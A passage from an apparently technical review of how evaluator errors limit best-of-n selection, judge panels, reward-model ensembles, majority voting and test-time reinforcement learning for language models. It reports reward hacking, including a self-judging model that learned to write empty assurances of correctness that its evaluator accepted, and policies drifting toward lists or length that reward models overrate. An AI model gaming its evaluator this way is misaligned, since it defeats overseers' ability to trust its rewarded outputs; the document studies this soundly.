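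Iyengar found the same trade-off with a language model that judged software repairs on SWE-bench Verified. When an agent made only one attempt per task, discarding repairs that the judge scored below 0.5 lowered the share of tasks solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because some discarded repairs were correct and the agent had no second attempt. A procedure that chose the threshold from a small labelled sample used no judge for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

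The formula applies to one prompt at a time, and using an average p can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose a model solves half of the prompts 40% of the time and never solves the other half. Its average accuracy is 20%, for which the formula gives a limit of 69% with the lenient verifier. But the limit is actually 86% on the first half and zero on the second, or 43% overall. Real models' accuracy varies this much between prompts. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B solved a set of competition maths problems 27% of the time on average. If the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts would have included a correct answer 96% of the time. They did so only 61% of the time, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

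A better generator may raise the limit less than the formula suggests, because f can rise along with p, as it did in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. Iyengar used the expanded tests of the coding benchmark HumanEval to find wrong programs, then measured what share of them passed the original tests. The share was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% for GPT-4o, and it correlated almost perfectly with model strength across 17 models. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) had already reported this pattern and argued that false positives limit what repeated sampling can achieve.

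Reward models can accept more wrong answers from a larger model, but a developer can correct for much of this by adjusting the score an answer needs to pass. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 reward models that Iyengar tested accepted more wrong maths answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than from an 8-billion-parameter one. That fell to 9 of the 19 after he reset the thresholds so that 90% of each Llama model's correct answers passed. This correction isn't possible with pass-or-fail tests, because they have no threshold to adjust.

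### Graded scores

With a reward model, the developer usually keeps the output with the highest score. When n is large, this works like a very strict threshold, because the winner has to outscore all the other outputs. The limit therefore depends on t/f at the strictest thresholds. In the previous section's example, where the reward model scores outputs from 0 to 10, t/f was 4 at a threshold of 5 and 20 at a threshold of 8. At p = 0.2, a random output above the threshold has a 50% chance of being good in the first case and an 83% chance in the second. The limit of best-of-n depends on t/f above 8, where there may be very few test outputs to measure.

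Dorner and colleagues derive the limit from the bottom-left corner of the ROC curve, where thresholds are strictest. If the curve leaves the corner with slope m, accuracy tends to

pm / (pm + 1 − p)

as n grows, so m takes the place of t/f. If some correct outputs score higher than every wrong one, the curve starts above the corner and the limit is 100%. For scores that come in steps, such as marks out of ten, Iyengar shows that the limit is the share of correct outputs among those with the top mark.

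The accuracy of best-of-n at any particular n depends on the whole curve. A wrong output wins if it scores higher than all n − 1 others. Let F be the share of wrong outputs that score higher than it does, and T(F) the share of correct ones that do. Another random output then scores lower with probability

ψ(F) = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F)).

F is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and any of the n outputs could be the wrong one that wins. This gives Dorner and colleagues' formula:

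accuracy = 1 − n(1 − p) ∫₀¹ ψ(F)ⁿ⁻¹ dF.

For n = 2, the formula reduces to p² + 2p(1 − p)A, where A is the area under the ROC curve, which equals the accuracy on pairs. This accuracy on a given prompt determines the best-of-2 result for that prompt exactly, but not the result for larger n.

Two invented reward models show how much it leaves open. Model A gives the same high score to every correct output and to 40% of the wrong ones, and a low score to the rest. Model B gives a high score to 60% of the correct outputs and a low score to everything else. Both rank 80% of pairs correctly if ties count half, and at the threshold between high and low scores both have a J of 0.6. With ties broken at random and p = 0.2, their results are:

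| Outputs drawn | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 36% | 45% |
| 16 | 38% | 88% |
| 64 | 38% | almost 100% |

A developer who compared them at n = 2 would find no difference.

Dorner and colleagues prove that this problem is general. For any reward model whose limit is below 100%, and any range of n over which a developer has measured its accuracy, two other reward models can match those measurements as closely as one likes, one with a limit of 100% and the other with a limit of zero. The zero case needs only a rare wrong output that scores higher than every other output. If a model writes such an output once in 10,000 attempts, it appears in about 1% of batches of 100, where it is easily missed. In batches of 100,000, it almost always appears and is chosen.

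If a reward model's ROC curve is concave, meaning that it never gets steeper from left to right, a stricter threshold never lowers the share of correct outputs among those accepted. Dorner and colleagues prove that this kind of decline then cannot happen, because drawing more outputs never lowers the accuracy of best-of-n. But even with a concave curve, early results cannot rule out that accuracy approaches 100% as more outputs are drawn.

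The researchers tested the theory with Qwen3 and Llama models as both generators and judges on grade-school and competition maths. The judges reasoned about each answer and then scored it from 0 to 10, usually averaged over five tries. For a few questions, the researchers drew 1,000 answers, estimated each judge's ROC curve and predicted the accuracy of selection. The predictions were very close to the measured accuracies. However, both the curves and the measured accuracies came from the same 1,000 answers, so the test confirms the formula but doesn't show that a developer could forecast results from a small sample.

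On one question, several judges gave almost identical results when choosing among up to three answers, but diverged with more. The same happened on the full grade-school set, where a 4-billion-parameter judge matched a 32-billion-parameter one when there were few answers to choose from and fell behind when there were more. Dorner and colleagues also tried drawing answers until one passed a threshold. This beat best-of-n at the same average number of answers, but the advantage disappeared as that number grew, as their theory predicts.

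Measuring the verifier's errors sometimes makes forecasts more accurate. Iyengar estimated t, f and the spread of p from small labelled samples. With a simulated verifier that accepts or rejects answers, his forecasts for up to 8,192 answers were off by 1.9 percentage points on average, while a curve fitted to the early results was off by 7.6. When the system instead submitted the software repair with the highest score, the fitted curve was more accurate, with an error of 1.6 points compared with 3.3 for his method. Forecasting that case requires knowing how the very highest scores are distributed, and a small sample contains few of them.

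### Asking more judges

The same limit can apply to a trained policy. Dorner and colleagues consider reinforcement learning with a verifier that accepts or rejects each output and never changes its verdict on a given output. As the penalty for moving away from the starting model shrinks to zero, the best policy becomes the starting model restricted to the outputs that the verifier accepts. Its accuracy is again pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

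The 70% accurate evaluator in the first section could train a policy that is always correct because its random errors average out over many judgements. Best-of-n normally uses only one judgement per output. With a 70% accurate judge and 20% of outputs correct (p = 0.2), the chance that the chosen output is correct approaches only 37% as n grows. Developers can try to average out the errors here too by having several judges evaluate each output.

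If the judges err independently, this works very well. Suppose nine judges are each right 70% of the time. The majority is right whenever at least five of them are, and the chance of that is

Σ (k = 5 to 9) C(9, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3⁹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.90,

where C(9, k) counts the ways to choose k judges out of nine. This calculation goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his theorem on juries in 1785. The nine judges together are about as good as the lenient verifier above, so they raise the limit at p = 0.2 from 37% to about 70%. Requiring all nine to accept raises it to 99.8%, though the developer then needs about 124 answers on average to find one that passes.

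Shared errors remove most of this benefit. Suppose that a fifth of the wrong answers fool every judge, and that the judges err independently on all other answers, at rates that keep each judge 70% accurate. The majority still accepts about 20% of wrong answers, and the limit at p = 0.2 is 53%. Requiring unanimity in this case lowers the limit to 5%, because all nine judges accept only 4% of correct answers but 20% of wrong ones.

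In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how independent real judges are. The judges were nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they were tested on four tasks. In MNLI and SNLI, they decided whether a statement follows from a short text, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose the more likely of two hypotheses. A hundred people had labelled each item in these three tasks, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct. In the fourth task, the judges picked the better of two answers from RewardBench.

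Two judges' errors have a correlation of 1 if they always fail on the same items and 0 if their failures are unrelated. On MNLI, the average over all pairs of judges was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes. For k judges with average correlation r, it is

k / (1 + (k − 1)r),

which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. However many judges join the panel, the number cannot exceed 1/r, which is about 2.6 here.

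| Task | Panel majority | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

For the three labelled sets, the predictions already allow for some items being harder for every judge. On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time.

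The comparison with the best single judge is somewhat unfair to the panel, because a developer needs correct labels to know which judge is best. The average judge on MNLI was right 67.5% of the time, so the panel's 72% is an improvement for a developer who would otherwise pick a judge at random.

Errors in the reference labels may also inflate the correlation. If most of the hundred people are wrong about an item, every judge that gets it right is counted as making the same error. But mistaken labels probably do not explain most of the result, because the effective number of votes rose only to 2.67 on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and it was also low on RewardBench, which does not use these labels.

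Choosing judges from different companies helped little. In each of the three most correlated pairs, the two judges came from different families, and Claude and Gemini were the most correlated. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the number of effective votes to 1.93, and asking the judges to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94. Kohli also tried other ways of combining the votes, such as giving more weight to the more accurate judges. Among the methods that worked consistently, the best closed only about 11% of the gap between the panel's performance and that predicted for independent judges, and only on one task.

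For best-of-n, extra verdicts raise the limit only if they raise t/f. Iyengar tested this with eight language-model judges, comparing one call to a random judge with the majority verdict of nine such calls. On competition maths, using nine calls raised the share of correct answers accepted (t) from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also raised the share of wrong answers accepted (f) from 50.7% to 53.4%. Because t/f fell slightly, the extra calls didn't help, and the share of problems solved changed by at most 0.3 percentage points. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and a majority vote is more likely than a single call to accept such answers.

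On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, nine judge calls reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. With 64 answers to choose from, this raised the share of questions solved by 4.8 percentage points. Even a good way of combining evaluators may not work as well on another task, so a developer has to test a panel on the task at hand. Iyengar also tried a score that pools many weak verifiers. On competition maths, the answer with the highest pooled score was correct 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for the judges. On GPQA, it was correct about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% for a single judge call.

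A developer can also let the model vote by drawing many answers and returning the most common one, which needs no separate evaluator.

### Averaging reward models

An *ensemble* of reward models can average its members' scores, take the lowest or penalize disagreement. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared these options in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Overoptimization is the stage at which the evaluator's score keeps rising while the true reward falls. The researchers treated a large reward model's scores as the true reward and trained five much smaller models on its preferences. In some runs, they flipped a quarter of the preferences to imitate disagreement between human raters.

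In best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 outputs, ensembles of five reward models improved the final true reward by up to about 30% over the average single reward model, and by up to about 75% when the training preferences contained flipped labels. With flipped labels, selecting by the ensemble's plain average score still led to overoptimization. Taking the lowest score or subtracting a penalty for disagreement prevented this, because both methods lower the score of a wrong output that only some of the models rate highly.

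Under reinforcement learning, these two cautious methods reduced overoptimization, and they eliminated it when Coste and colleagues added a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced the true reward. The five reward models had the same pretrained starting model and training data, so they differed only in a randomly initialized final layer and the order of the training examples.

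Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, asked whether greater differences between evaluators would help. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, which also gave each model a different sample of text. They then fine-tuned each one five times on the same preferences. The resulting reward models were usually within a point of each other in accuracy on held-out comparisons. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs ranked the same 16 outputs, they chose different winners more than half the time.

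In best-of-n on a summarization task, ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs chose summaries that beat the original model's 90.0% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for single reward models. A larger reward model judged these comparisons. Under reinforcement learning, overoptimization was most common with single reward models and least common with ensembles from different pretraining runs.

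Averaging several reward models did not correct the errors they all shared. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant for helpfulness, the share of its answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and became shorter and less specific when it was for factual accuracy. All five reward models favoured these changes. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models disagree about outputs similar to their training data but make the same mistakes about outputs far from it, which is where reinforcement learning takes the policy.

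*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging reward models reduces *reward hacking*, in which a policy raises its score by exploiting the evaluator's errors, and derives how fast the average converges as more reward models are added. But averaging over more training runs removes only the errors that differ between runs, so if every run overrates lists, the average does too.

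### Which errors averaging removes

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate the two kinds of error mathematically. Suppose each judge's score for an output is its true quality, plus an error c that all judges share, plus an error u of the judge's own. If these errors are independent of each other, the average score of k judges has an error with variance

Var(c) + Var(u) / k.

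Adding judges shrinks the second term and leaves the first unchanged. The expected disagreement between judges, measured as the variance of their scores around the average, is

Var(u) × (k − 1) / k.

Disagreement among judges does not measure the error they share, so they can disagree a great deal while their average is reliable, or agree closely while they are all wrong. A penalty for disagreement, like the one Coste and colleagues used, protects against an output that some judges overrate but not against one that they all overrate.

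The judges' scores alone cannot reveal a shared error. If all the judges give high scores to answers formatted as lists, lists may really be better, or the judges may all overrate them by the same amount. The scores would be the same in either case. Afrin and Shihab prove that telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence about quality or further assumptions.

Only errors that differ between outputs to the same prompt affect selection. If the judges overrate every answer to a prompt equally, the best answer still wins. For errors that do differ, Afrin and Shihab bound how much the winning score overstates true quality. If v is the variance of the average error and extreme errors are no more common than under a normal distribution, the expected overstatement is at most

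√(2v ln n).

For example, suppose each judge's errors have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with the other judges' errors. With 16 outputs, the bound is 2.4 for one judge, 1.8 for five and 1.7 for an unlimited number. With 256 outputs, the bound for five judges rises to 2.6, which is higher than the bound for one judge with 16, so considering more outputs can cancel the benefit of adding judges.

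Afrin and Shihab also tested every possible panel from a set of five judges. For each of 120 grade-school maths questions, the judges scored 32 answers from a very small model. The full panel picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8 points), and it overstated the quality of its picks much less. No other way of combining the scores clearly beat averaging them. But the panel picked a correct answer for only 10% of the questions, while a perfect selector would have done so for about 37%. The model solved only 3% of the questions per attempt, so the results may not apply to stronger models.

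Collecting enough outside evidence can be difficult. Afrin and Shihab devised a way to set a guaranteed upper limit on the loss from selection by comparing the judges' scores with two separate measures of quality. With 80 pairs of answers, the limit was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a useful one would require about 100,000 pairs.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on grade-school maths. The reward for each solution was the probability that an evaluator would answer "yes" when asked whether it was correct. With the model as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as when solutions were checked against known answers. When training continued much longer, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed, because the model had learned to write empty assurances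 that its answer was the only logical conclusion, and the evaluator accepted them.

Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the verdicts of four evaluators, the model itself and three models from other developers. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the model found phrases that most of the evaluators accepted. They also tested the single evaluator again, this time showing it the correct answers to some training questions. Accuracy stayed stable when the evaluator saw 10% of the answers and fell only slightly when it saw 1%.

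## Votes of the model itself

*Self-consistency*, which returns the most frequent of a model's sampled answers, works when wrong answers differ from each other while correct answers agree. It needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, so it suits maths far better than essays.

Researchers usually call the winner the majority answer, but it only needs more votes than any other answer, not more than half. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of answering each of two questions correctly. On question A, twelve wrong answers have a 5% chance each. On question B, one wrong answer has a 45% chance, and many others share the remaining 15%. The table shows how often the vote is right if a coin toss settles ties.

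| Answers sampled | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 16 | 95% | 41% |
| 64 | over 99.9% | 33% |
| 1,024 | over 99.9% | 4% |

As the number of votes grows, the accuracy of voting on a test set approaches the share of questions on which the model's most frequent answer is correct. This share can be low. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the most frequent answer was wrong on 26% of the questions in MATH-500 and 73% of those in AIME 2024, a set of 30 harder competition problems.

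Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two ways a vote can go wrong. For a question with two possible answers, the chance that m samples fail to elect the model's more frequent answer is at most

exp(−2md²),

where d is the distance between that answer's probability and 50%. If the answer has a 60% chance, the bound is 28% for 64 samples and 0.6% for 256. The other error occurs when the more frequent answer is itself wrong, and extra samples do nothing about it. The votes cannot reveal it either, just as the scores of a panel of judges cannot reveal an error that all its members share.

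### Training on the vote

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) bases the reward on the vote. Its method, test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), trains a model on the test questions without their answers. The model writes 64 responses to each question, and the most frequent final answer becomes the label. A response earns 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 otherwise. The training step uses 32 of the 64 responses. The updated model then votes again, so the labels can change during training.

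The table shows the percentage of questions that three models answered correctly before and after training, in a single attempt.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

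On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned almost as fast from its own votes as from the correct answers to the same questions. The gains on GPQA were much smaller. One likely reason is that GPQA is multiple choice, so wrong votes are split among only a few options and one of these can more easily outvote the correct answer.

The trained model also passed the initial model's majority-vote score. On AMC, another set of competition problems, single answers from the trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored more than 20 points higher than the initial model's vote over 16 samples. Single answers from the trained 7B model beat the initial vote over 64 samples on every benchmark that Zuo and colleagues compared. If the evaluator is the initial vote, these results contradict the error-rate version of the ceiling claim. But the evaluator improved along with the policy, and the trained model's majority vote still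 scored higher than its single answers, so the policy had not overtaken its final evaluator.

If the model had ended up giving its initial majority answer to every question, its final accuracy would have equalled that of the initial vote. The majority answer must therefore have changed on many questions, probably because training on some questions helped the model answer others.

Some of what carried over may have been basic. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 26% of the easiest problems in MATH-500 but 36% of the medium ones, which suggests that something besides mathematical skill was also holding it back. After training on the easiest problems, it solved 71% of them, and its average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. The limit was 3,072 tokens, so many of the early responses may have rambled without giving a usable answer.

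### Why most of the rewards were right

Zuo and colleagues report that when Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME 2024, only 37% of its majority-vote labels were correct, yet 92% of its rewards were. Their explanation is that a wrong label still gives the right reward to most wrong answers. If the label is 12 and the correct answer is 15, a response of 20 correctly earns 0. The model's wrong answers varied widely, so few matched a wrong label.

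This explains the 92%, but a high share of correct rewards does not mean that training moves in the right direction. Suppose a model writes 16 responses to a question. One wrong answer appears twice, the correct answer appears once, and the other 13 responses each give a different wrong answer.

| Responses | Reward | Is the reward right? | Reward minus group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 with the repeated wrong answer | 1 | No | +0.875 |
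| 1 with the correct answer | 0 | No | −0.125 |
| 13 with other wrong answers | 0 | Yes | −0.125 |

Thirteen of the 16 rewards (81%) are right, but the update makes the repeated wrong answer more likely and every other answer, including the correct one, less likely. The vote accepts 2 of the 15 wrong responses and rejects the only correct one, so Youden's J is negative (1 − 0.13 − 1 = −0.13) despite the high accuracy. Rejecting all 16 responses would have been right 94% of the time, but the model would have learned nothing.

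The same caution applies to the real figure of 92%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B initially solved 12.9% of the AIME problems per attempt, so an evaluator that rejected every answer would have been right about 87% of the time, which is only slightly worse.

The 37% probably matters more for explaining why TTRL worked. When a question's label is correct, every reward for that question is right, and when it is wrong, training reinforces a wrong answer, though usually a different one for each question. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which these inconsistent errors cancel out across a batch of questions, while the correct labels push in a common direction. The errors would not cancel out if the model made the same mistake on many questions, such as always forgetting a negative root.

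One possible remedy is to give some reward to answers that lose the vote. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Huang and Li, 2026) describes a case where a correct answer gets four votes and a wrong one gets seven, so majority voting gives the correct answer no reward. Their method rewards each answer according to its frequency and the model's confidence while writing it, with a bonus for rare answers written confidently. With this method, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 19.8% accuracy on AIME 2024, compared with 15.8% with TTRL. The method still relies on the model's own confidence, so it helps only where the model is more confident when it is right.

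### Lock-in and collapse

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove what happens if each question keeps its initial majority answer throughout training. Let p be the probability of that answer and λ the price of moving away from the current policy. If training maximized the reward fully in each round, the new probability would be

p × e^(1/λ) / (p × e^(1/λ) + 1 − p).

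With λ = 1, an answer that starts at 20% would rise to 40%, 65%, 83% and 93% in four rounds. A real training step produces a smaller rise, but the policy still ends up always giving its initial majority answer, right or wrong. For question B above, accuracy would fall from 40% to zero.

He and colleagues checked this by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 maths problems, one at a time, with a reward for confident responses. In 22 cases, training only made the model more confident in the answer it already preferred. Effects on other problems were less predictable. When they trained on six problems where the highest-scoring response was usually wrong, the model began to correctly answer two unrelated problems it had been getting wrong.

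Training on a large set of problems eventually fails. A model trained with majority voting on about 17,000 problems at first matched or beat the same model trained with correct labels. Its accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising. Gupta and Joshi report that in one such run the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps. He et al. tried five rewards based on votes or confidence and tuned each one's settings, but even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps. How training failed depended on the reward. Rewarding the total probability of a response produced very short answers, because each extra token lowers it. Rewarding low average uncertainty produced repetitive text.

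Over 600 steps, training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. He and colleagues suggest that a model can memorize answers to a few problems without changing much elsewhere. They found that the policy moved about half as far from its starting point with 32 problems as with 512. The stability of training on small sets is consistent with the success of TTRL, whose test sets contain at most a few hundred questions.

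A model's average accuracy can also rise while it gets worse on some problems. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked each problem through TTRL training with three models. Across AIME 2025 and MATH-500, accuracy fell on 21.6% of problems that the models could initially solve, while the models learned only 0.7%. The weakest model, Llama-3.2-3B, got worse on 54% of the MATH-500 problems, but its overall score rose from 43.9% to 52.1% because it became more consistent on problems it could already solve. Qwen3-4B, which already solved most problems reliably, got worse on only 0.8%.

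Lin and colleagues found that the correct answer often won some early votes on problems that the model later got wrong. For Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500, the correct answer initially won about 58% of the votes on these problems, but almost none by the last third of training. The winning answer changed often early in training, and once it stopped changing, a wrong winner rarely lost its lead. Lin and colleagues used these changes, which a developer can track without labels, to weaken or skip risky updates. This cut the share of problems on which Llama-3.2-3B got worse from 60.2% to 28.0%.

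Hwang and colleagues explain why the early votes matter so much. When two answers are close, a few lucky samples can put either one ahead, and the reward then widens its lead. They derived the probability of each outcome from the initial gap, the sampling noise and how updating one answer changes the others. In one simulated question with two close leaders, the runner-up won 30% of the time.

They then trained three models on multiple-choice questions and treated a question as decided when one option reached 95% probability. In the runs they continued for 300 steps, none of the 1,792 decided questions changed its answer. Predictions made before training beat a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes. The option that led at the start won 83% of the time when each question had its own training run, but only 68% of the time when 64 questions shared one model. The experiments used single-letter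 answers and models of at most 7 billion parameters, so the predictions may not carry over to long written solutions.

A developer can therefore treat a close vote as a sign that the outcome is uncertain. Wang and colleagues use the winning answer's share of the vote to make updates on such questions more cautious. Their method matched or beat the best existing variant of TTRL in 24 of 30 comparisons, but it cannot correct a wrong answer that wins easily.

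### A little outside verification

A model's votes cannot reveal a mistake it makes confidently, so correcting one requires information from outside the model. A small amount can be enough. Rentschler and Roberts stabilized a self-judging model by giving its evaluator 1% of the correct answers. Gupta and Joshi describe three other approaches.

One project used the proof checker Lean to test the majority answer before rewarding it. Averaged over nine benchmarks, a model trained this way scored 35.40%, compared with 35.56% for training on correct answers. Another project obtained correct labels for 20% of the problems. This prevented collapse when the researchers chose which problems to label, but not when they picked them at random. Hwang and colleagues' predictions might help with that choice, because they identify questions whose outcome is still open. Questions on which a large majority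 of votes agree on a wrong answer would need a different method, because the votes give no sign of the error.

The third approach used a verifier with a precision of only 25–39%. Giving extra weight to the votes it approved beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Discarding the votes it rejected made the results worse. On hard questions, where most answers are wrong, such a verifier can still raise the odds of a correct answer, but it is too unreliable to override the vote.

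A model can sometimes check its own solutions if the task makes checking easy. He et al. trained two Qwen3 base models on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Each model judged its own solutions, and accuracy kept improving without the collapse seen with confidence rewards. The share of correct rewards fell around step 200, then recovered. However, the 1.7-billion-parameter base model succeeded with only one of the two checking prompts they tried.

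### Improvement from random rewards

He and colleagues also trained on 32 problems chosen so that almost all the initial majority answers were wrong. The model still improved on AIME 2024 and AMC, so correct labels cannot be the only source of such gains.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths questions and, in one version, decided each reward by a coin toss. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose even though such a reward has a J of 0.

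| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, from 49.4% |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The starting model's majority answer | 27.1 points |
| A majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 points |
| A coin toss | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 points |

Random rewards had little effect on Llama and OLMo models or made them worse. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the gains from rewards unrelated to correctness nearly disappeared on AIME 2025, whose questions were newer than the model. The change in its score there ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 4.5.

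Researchers have proposed three explanations, and each has different consequences for the ceiling claim.

In a revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to *clipping*, a rule in the training algorithm that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a token at 10% can rise only to 12% before the rule blocks further increases. A token at 90% never reaches the limit, because its probability cannot exceed 100%. Random rewards can therefore strengthen habits that are already common. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had a useful habit of writing Python code, which it did in 65% of its solutions, although it could not run the code. These solutions were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training with random or wrong rewards, the model wrote code in over 90% of its solutions.

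The habit of writing code cannot explain the whole gain. If both kinds of solution had stayed as accurate as before, writing code every time would have raised accuracy from 49.4% to 60.9%, about half of the 21.4-point gain. The solutions themselves must also have become more accurate. If clipping is the cause, the gain came from a bias in the algorithm and a good habit in the starting model, and the evaluator's accuracy did not limit it because the evaluator contributed nothing.

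*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) proposes contamination as the explanation, meaning the model had already seen the test questions. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, while Llama-3.1-8B managed 3.8%. On new problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the effect to particular layers, where training appears to switch the model from reasoning to recall. But its tests count every question that went from wrong to right as leaked, which assumes part of what they are meant to show. If contamination is the main cause, the rising score reflects memory rather than mathematical ability, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether an evaluator can limit ability.

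The third explanation, from *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), is the strength of the starting model. The paper finds the effect of clipping too small to produce the gains and also reports gains in models outside the Qwen family. A strong model writes fewer wrong responses, so a random reward reinforces fewer of them by accident and does less damage. If so, the gains may be real, but their size depends on the model rather than the evaluator.

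*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that none of these explanations is complete. Random rewards improved some OLMo models even on newly generated arithmetic problems, whose answers the models could not have memorized. The paper also compares two versions of the same model, one from the end of general pretraining and one from slightly later, after some training on more focused data. Both were trained on identical responses with identical random rewards. When the responses came from the later version, accuracy rose by an average of 2.9 points for the earlier version and 13.7 for the later one. Both versions received the same accidental rewards for wrong responses, so the number of those rewards cannot explain the difference.

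In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the maths questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. They conclude that random rewards can bring out abilities the model already has, provided the prompt triggers them.

The best runs make random rewards look more useful than they are. In the experiment with identical responses, the later version reached 80% in one run, but its average gain across the 16 runs in that group was only 4.5 points. To find the 80% model, a developer has to test all 16 on problems with known answers. That test is also an evaluator, and it provides the information about correctness that the coin tosses lacked.

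Random rewards are the hardest case for the recognition version of the ceiling claim, which holds that training cannot reliably improve a policy in ways its evaluator cannot detect. Some policies improved when trained on random rewards, which cannot detect any improvement. This is consistent with the claim only because the gains were not reliable; they depended on the model, the prompt and the run. If clipping reliably improved some family of models, the claim would need an exception for improvements caused by the training algorithm itself.

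The results also affect how much credit other evaluators deserve. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, training with rewards based on correct answers gained only 7.7 points more than training with coin-toss rewards, and training with majority-vote rewards gained 5.7 points more. When they tried TTRL on ten models, it worked well on Qwen models but often failed on others, although Zuo and colleagues had reported gains for several Llama and Mistral models. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu also object that some reported gains are measured from understated baselines. A trained model should at least beat the original model given a standard prompt with a few worked examples, which requires no training.

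These doubts extend beyond TTRL, because 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model. Gupta and Joshi recommend testing more than one model family on questions newer than the models, and including a run with random rewards for comparison.

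## Reinforcement learning against an evaluator that makes mistakes

Unlike coin-toss rewards, most evaluators' rewards carry some information about correctness. Rad and colleagues derive how random errors in these rewards affect reinforcement learning. Under certain assumptions, the errors change how fast a policy improves but not how good it eventually becomes.

### How J sets the direction and speed of learning

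The derivation covers GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used algorithm that compares a group of answers to the same prompt. Each answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Let q be the chance that an answer is correct. The verifier accepts a share

s = q(1 − false negative rate) + (1 − q)(false positive rate)

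of all answers, so the rewards, which are 0 or 1, have a standard deviation of σ = √(s(1 − s)). Youden's J is the difference between the average rewards of correct and wrong answers. Subtracting the group's average leaves this difference unchanged, and dividing by σ gives

average advantage of correct answers − average advantage of wrong answers = J / σ.

The effect on q is easiest to follow through the log odds of a correct answer, z = ln(q / (1 − q)). Reinforcing a correct answer raises z in proportion to 1 − q, and reinforcing a wrong one lowers z in proportion to q. Correct answers make up a share q of the samples and wrong ones a share 1 − q, so the average change in z is proportional to q(1 − q) × J/σ. A small change in z changes q by q(1 − q) times as much. With a learning rate of η,

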